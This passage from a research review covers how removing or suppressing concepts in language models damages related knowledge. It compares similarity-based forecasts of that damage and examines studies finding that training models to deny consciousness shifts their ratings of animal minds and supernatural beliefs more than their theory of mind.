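The formula applies to one small step and to the average error on the retain set, so a close neighbor could get worse while the average improves. In Chen and colleagues' image experiments, the dot product of the gradients also rose during removal, so a forecast made at the start can be too optimistic. The experiments did confirm that removal is harder when the forget and retain sets are more alike, including with other removal methods.

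### Forecasts from activations

*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) compared Qin and colleagues' gradient measure with a simpler one, the cosine between two facts' activations at a single layer. The researchers edited facts in three language models with five methods and measured how much the output for other facts changed. The activation measure had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.92 with this change, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for the gradient measure. In Llama 3 8B, storing activations takes about 16 kilobytes per fact, while storing gradients takes 32 gigabytes.

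The advantage is clearer than its size. Two tables give different correlations for the same measure of change in Llama 3, 0.80 to 0.88 in one and 0.62 to 0.71 in the other. Baser and colleagues also chose pairs of facts that covered a wide range of changes, which tends to raise correlations. A large change in output isn't necessarily damage, because the model may still give the right answer.

Comparing activations can reveal connections that comparing topics would miss. In GPT-J, an older language model, the activations for the fact that Kate Winslet is British had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those for 1,257 of the other 11,426 facts. Some of this similarity may come from wording. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that removing "The capital of France is Paris" disrupted superficially similar facts, which also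 had very similar activations.

### When similarity fails to predict damage

Similarity can be almost useless for predicting what a model forgets during ordinary further training. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, trained language models on one new task at a time and measured what the models forgot. In a model with a billion weights, the similarity of texts, representations or gradients had a correlation with forgetting of less than 0.1.

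Jin and Ren got better results with a simple pattern in which forgetting equals α × β, where α is the strength of the new task and β is the fragility of the old example. A task with strength 2 causes twice as much forgetting on every example as a task with strength 1, but both damage the same examples most. For the main models they studied, this pattern explained more than half of the variation in forgetting, and adding two more such patterns explained at least 69 percent. To predict forgetting from a new task, they measured it on 30 examples after training and used earlier results to estimate the rest.

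Those tasks did not involve removing anything, and most of the old examples were probably unrelated to them. Similarity may matter more when a removal has a clear target with close neighbors. Still, the finding is a reason to check whether a forecast identifies concepts related to the target or just concepts that are easily damaged, such as "oboe" in image generators.

The forecasts differ in what they need and what they miss.

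| Basis of the forecast | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text and embeddings (Su and colleagues) | The texts and many earlier removals | How well the model knows each neighbor |
| Links between names (*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*) | A map of the subject and earlier removals | Damage outside the target |
| Gradient cosine (Qin and colleagues) | The weights and a gradient for each fact | Changes to facts that should stay the same |
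| Gradient dot product (Chen and colleagues) | Gradients for the forget and retain sets | Which neighbors suffer, and changes later in the removal |
| Activation cosine (Baser and colleagues) | Activations at one layer | Whether a change makes an answer wrong |
| Past forgetting (Jin and Ren) | Many earlier runs and a small test after the new one | Damage before the new run has begun |

None of the measures that use only the unedited model, including Wang and colleagues' overlap coefficient, can account for differences between removal methods.

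### What psychology would add

Research on human concepts suggests four predictors that a single distance between embeddings doesn't capture well.

Familiarity may help predict the damage. Patients with semantic dementia keep familiar concepts longer, and a model may likewise keep concepts it has learned well. A developer could measure familiarity by the model's accuracy or perplexity on a concept before the removal. None of Su and colleagues' 80 features measures it. How well the model has learned the target may matter too. According to *Confess What You Know* (2026), forget sets often don't match what the model has memorized, and this mismatch can make unlearning degrade the whole model.

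Typicality is another predictor, since atypical members of a category tend to share more features with neighboring categories. *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning* measures typicality by dividing an item's similarity to its own category by its similarity to others. A developer could calculate this score from embeddings. A car with an average similarity of 0.6 to other cars and 0.4 to other vehicles scores 1.5, while one with 0.5 to both scores 1 and is a borderline case.

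Removing a concept could damage two equally distant neighbors by different amounts, depending on how many features each has that the target lacks. Suppose the target has 16 features. One neighbor has 4 features, all shared with the target, and another has 16, of which it shares 8. If each feature has its own axis, both neighbors have a cosine of 0.5 with the target. But deleting all the target's features removes every feature of the first neighbor and only half of the second's.

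In the same example, the predicted damage is asymmetric, because deleting the small concept's 4 features would remove only a quarter of the target. Distance alone can't predict such unequal damage, which Bui and colleagues found in image generators.

No published study seems to test all four predictors against embedding distance. Studies of neighbors often select them by similarity alone. For example, *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues, 2026) measured damage for each removed image on the most similar retained image from the same class.

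### A possible test

A test could use everyday concepts, because psychologists have collected typicality ratings and lists of features for many of them. Researchers would choose neighbors that are the same embedding distance from a target but have different numbers of distinctive features. They would also match the neighbors for familiarity, as Rogers and colleagues did in their test of patients. Unrelated concepts with the same range of familiarity would serve as controls.

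Before removing any concept, the researchers would record three forecasts of the damage. The first would use embedding distance alone, the second would add familiarity, and the third would also add typicality and the share of each neighbor's features that the target has. They could also record a forecast from activation similarity for comparison. They would then remove each concept in a pair from a separate copy of the model, to the same degree, and compare how much each removal damages the other concept. A fair test would need targets and neighbors that were not used to fit the forecasts.

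The test should include removal methods with and without further training on other text. *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia* (2025) found that a network model matched the disease's progression better when it combined damage with relearning, so further training may also affect which concepts survive in an edited model.

If the share of features two concepts have in common improved the forecast at equal distance and familiarity, and correctly predicted which concept's removal would damage the other more, that would be good evidence for the shared-features explanation. If familiarity predicted losses equally well for neighbors and unrelated controls, the more likely cause would be a removal method that weakens the whole model. If the best predictor changed with the removal method, developers would need a separate forecast for each method.

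## What else changes when a model is trained to deny having a mind

To predict damage from semantic distance, researchers need to know what the removed concept includes, and people disagree about this for some concepts. Developers train chatbots not to claim consciousness, because such claims can reinforce a user's delusions or win more trust than the chatbot deserves. But it is unclear which related ideas the training should leave unchanged. It might affect theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want or intend. It might also affect a model's answers about the minds of animals, or about ghosts and God.

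Two studies by the same team of researchers, most of them at Google, found that training a model to deny having a mind damaged its belief in ghosts more than its theory of mind. This suggests that closeness in meaning doesn't predict the damage, because theory of mind seems the most closely related concept. In people, it includes attributing mental states to oneself.

### Reasoning about minds and attributing them

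*Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, March 2026) tested three small open models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. It compared each released model with the same model after reversing the effect of its safety training. In one theory-of-mind question, Sarah puts a can of soup containing a piece of broken glass in her basket, and the model has to predict whether she will pay for it or report it. Across three theory-of-mind tests, reversing the safety training changed accuracy by +2.4, −4.2 and +0.8 percentage points, none of them statistically significant.

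*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, July 2026), a follow-up by the same team, repeated two of the tests. One asks about the thoughts of characters in short stories, and the other asks where each person believes an object is after several people have moved it and talked about it. Accuracy changed by −1.43 points on the first (p = .539) and +0.17 on the second (p = .866). The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the reversal had no effect.

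If safety training had damaged theory of mind, reversing it should have raised the scores. The 95 percent confidence intervals include gains of up to 3.2 and 2.1 points, so large damage is unlikely, but the tests don't rule out a small loss. The story test has only 70 questions, and in the March study neither Llama's 8.6-point drop on it nor the smaller Gemma's 10-point rise was significant.

The models' answers changed much more on questions about which things have minds. Both studies used a standard questionnaire with questions such as "To what extent does a cheetah experience emotions?" and "To what extent does the ocean have consciousness?", answered on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (very much). The human comparison comes from 500 US residents who answered most of the same questions in 2023. The table gives the average ratings from the July study. Its third column of ratings comes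 from an experiment, described below, that pushed the models toward claiming consciousness.

| Rated | Safety-trained model | Effect of safety training reversed | Consciousness direction added | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology, such as cars | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Mountains, oceans, trees, wind | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
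| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | – |

Every rating except the one for humans rose significantly after the reversal, so safety training had apparently lowered them. Closeness to the target is a poor predictor of how much a rating rose. The ratings for mountains and oceans rose by 2.1 points, as much as the rating for chatbots, although a chatbot is surely more like the model than a mountain is. Kim and colleagues didn't measure semantic distance, so this comparison of closeness rests on judgment.

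Belief in the supernatural rose too. On a scale from 0 (definitely doesn't exist) to 3 (definitely exists), the average for 13 items such as ghosts, karma and astrology rose from 1.20 to 1.63. Belief in God rose from 4.58 to 4.81 on a six-point scale, but this result depends on how the models answer. In the March study, which used a ten-point scale, it rose by 2.9 points when the models wrote out their reasoning first and by 0.4 when they answered directly.

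### The consciousness direction

The researchers wanted to know whether a model's denial of its own consciousness helps to cause the other changes. They used a dataset that other researchers had released, with 3,096 prompts and answers that either affirmed or denied that the model is conscious. They then averaged the activations for each kind of answer, subtracted the "deny" average from the "affirm" average, and scaled the result to length 1. The result is the consciousness direction, v. Adding it to an activation x with strength c gives

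x′ = x + cv

Adding this direction raised the same ratings as the reversal did, by about twice as much. Kim and colleagues only considered strengths that raised the model's ratings of itself by 2 to 7 points, so that increase was expected, and the main finding is that other ratings changed too.

Denying its own consciousness may not be what makes a model rate animals lower. In Gemma 2 9B, reversing the safety training raised the model's rating for animals from 2.92 to 4.12, while its rating of its own consciousness hardly moved, from 0.00 to 0.15. This suggests the two can change separately, although the self-rating rose by about 2 points when the same model reasoned before answering. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established the cause.

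Another possibility is that the added direction simply makes a model give higher ratings. All the averages ended up between 6.8 and 7.5, so the models now rated a car about the same as a human being. Ratings for humans stayed flat, but they were already at that level. The original questionnaire checks for this with 15 control questions about ordinary properties, such as how durable or lethargic a thing is. Hortensius, Kent and colleagues (2021) used this check with people in *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour*. Neither study of the models reports ratings for the control questions.

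The consciousness direction also somewhat damaged theory of mind. Accuracy on the test about moved objects fell by 6.8 points from 40.5 percent (p < .001), although the paper's summary reports no impairment. Accuracy on the story test fell by 4.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, objects that this direction represents a tendency to give one kind of answer about oneself, not a conscious state. If adding the direction changes the answers, that shows only that they depend on whatever produces such answers. This is a good objection to treating the answers as evidence of consciousness, but the side effects on other answers occur whether or not the direction represents a conscious state.

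### Measuring similarity between the directions

Kim and colleagues also looked for the side effects in Llama's activations. They built a direction for attributing minds by subtracting the average activation for answers that deny consciousness, such as "I don't think the average robot has consciousness", from the average for answers that affirm it. They built a theory-of-mind direction from correct and incorrect answers to the story test, and a safety direction from refusals of harmful requests and answers that complied. They calculated the cosine between the safety direction and each of the other two in all 32 layers. They did this for the version of Llama trained only to predict text and for the version trained further to follow instructions safely.

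An angle above 90 degrees means two directions are partly opposed. On average, the further training widened the angle between safety and mind attribution from 100 to 110 degrees, and between safety and consciousness from 94 to 100. The angle between safety and theory of mind stayed at 86. Llama apparently came to represent attributing a mind to something as a little like complying with a harmful request.

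A control experiment makes this more convincing. When the researchers asked about physical properties of the same robots and cheetahs, such as a robot's durability, they found no significant shift. The change therefore concerns mental states, not robots and cheetahs in general. But the comparison covers only one model, and the further training taught it much more than safety.

These angles wouldn't have been a good basis for a forecast, since all three were close to right angles before the further training. The cosine between the consciousness and mind-attribution directions was about 0.26, though, so adding one unit of the first also moves an activation 0.26 units along the second. This helps explain why the ratings rose together. Kim and colleagues don't report the cosine between consciousness and theory of mind, which a developer would need to predict whether theory of mind survives.

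Some evidence suggests that the two are separate in people as well. Hortensius and colleagues found that people's scores on the mind-attribution questionnaire didn't predict how well they understood characters' false beliefs, though they consider the evidence inconclusive. The separation may not hold in every model. Kim and colleagues mention, without giving figures, that all the models they examined at the start of their project got worse at theory of mind when they suppressed claims of consciousness, and that this changed with newer releases.

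### Whether a lower rating for animals is damage

It is easy to tell when a model has got worse at generating pictures of donkeys or horses, because we can see whether the pictures look right. We can't check a rating of 4 for the minds of animals in the same way. It could be an error, an unintended but harmless side effect, or a defensible view.

Some low ratings would be errors by the standards of current science. In 2024, the philosopher Kristin Andrews and two colleagues launched the *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, whose signatories see strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, but only a "realistic possibility" of it in other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. In *Animal emotions and consciousness*, Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024) surveyed 100 researchers of animal behavior and found that 89 percent thought most or all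 non-primate mammals have emotions, but only 53 percent thought most or all fish do. The respondents chose to take part, so they may be unusually interested in the subject.

The questionnaire's five animal questions mix easy cases with hard ones. They cover the emotions of cheetahs, the intentions of cows, the consciousness of reptiles, whether insects have minds of their own, and whether fish have free will. It is reasonable to doubt that fish have free will, but most experts would disagree with a model that denies cheetahs have emotions, and the average rating doesn't distinguish between the two answers.

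The human average isn't a standard of truth either. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* reports that the models' answers to 95 questions from a long-running US survey moved toward human answers, as its title suggests. On life after death, for example, with answers scored from −1 (no) to +1 (yes), the models' average rose from −0.73 to +0.53 when the researchers added the consciousness direction, and the human average is +0.61. But when rating which things have minds, the safety-trained models were closest to people overall. In the four categories that people also rated, their ratings differed from the human averages by 0.6 points on average, compared with 1.6 after the reversal and 3.8 with the consciousness direction. The reversal brought only the rating for animals closer to the human average.

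Making a model's answers match people's would sometimes make the model worse. The supernatural item that rose most with the consciousness direction was vampires, from 0.84 to 2.12, which is slightly above "probably exists". Few developers would consider disbelief in vampires to be damage. People also differ from one another, so a US average can't settle what a model used worldwide should answer. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) cites studies in which children and younger adults attributed human qualities to things more readily than older adults, and some in which people in China and Japan attributed minds more readily than people in Western countries.

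Averaging over models hides further disagreement. The safety-trained Llama rated animals at 6.23, almost exactly the human average, while both Gemma models rated them at about 3. But Llama also rated technology at 4.84, far above the 1.86 that people gave.

Kim and colleagues argue that the lower ratings were unintended, but they didn't examine the developers' training data, which could have included answers about animals or ghosts. The lower ratings could affect the choices models make. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) reports that when larger models had to choose between a human and a chimpanzee, nearly all favored whichever had the greater mental capacities. A model that decides this way and underestimates an animal's mind might give the animal too little weight. Nobody seems to have tested whether reversing safety training changes such choices.

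### Lost ability and changed belief

Most of the damage in earlier experiments was lost ability, such as failing to draw a donkey or to answer a biology question. In these two studies, the theory-of-mind tests measure ability, while the questionnaires measure the views a model states when asked. A model can change its stated view of animal minds while keeping everything it knows about animals. The low ratings rose again without any new information about cheetahs or oceans, which suggests safety training had changed how the models answered more than what they knew.

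A larger study makes the same distinction for claims about the self. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models to rate, from 0 to 1, how far they agreed with statements about distress. The quarter of models least likely to claim such experiences averaged 0.19 when they answered as themselves but 0.47 when they answered as a typical person, so they could still produce the answers they didn't give as themselves.

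A model's stated beliefs can also be shallow. Šekrst asked a model with about a billion weights whether it was conscious, and it denied this 23 times out of 25. When told to answer in a single word without hedging, it denied being conscious only 15 times and claimed to be conscious 9 times. A questionnaire may therefore record a habit that depends on the form of the question rather than a stable view.

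But changing the beliefs a model states can also change its behavior. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained small models to believe that they were worthless or worthy. On tasks unrelated to the questionnaire that measured these beliefs, the "worthless" models were less likely to state a need of their own, by 12 to 15 percentage points in four of the five sets of models tested. Training a model to deny having a mind might likewise affect what it does, which a questionnaire can't measure.

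The results may not apply to other models. Kim and colleagues tested only three, all small and from 2024, and developers differ in what they train models to say about themselves. In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) had about 40 conversations with each of 115 models. Eighty-four of the models denied having preferences or experience in no more than a quarter of their conversations at either of the two points where DeTure checked.

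Plisiecki and colleagues' comparison suggests a better test for the animal questions. Researchers could have a model rate each animal as itself and then as a zoologist would, and also ask it factual questions about animal behavior. If safety training lowered only the ratings the model gave as itself, it would have changed the model's expressed belief. If it also made the zoologist ratings and factual answers worse, it would have damaged the model's knowledge of animals.
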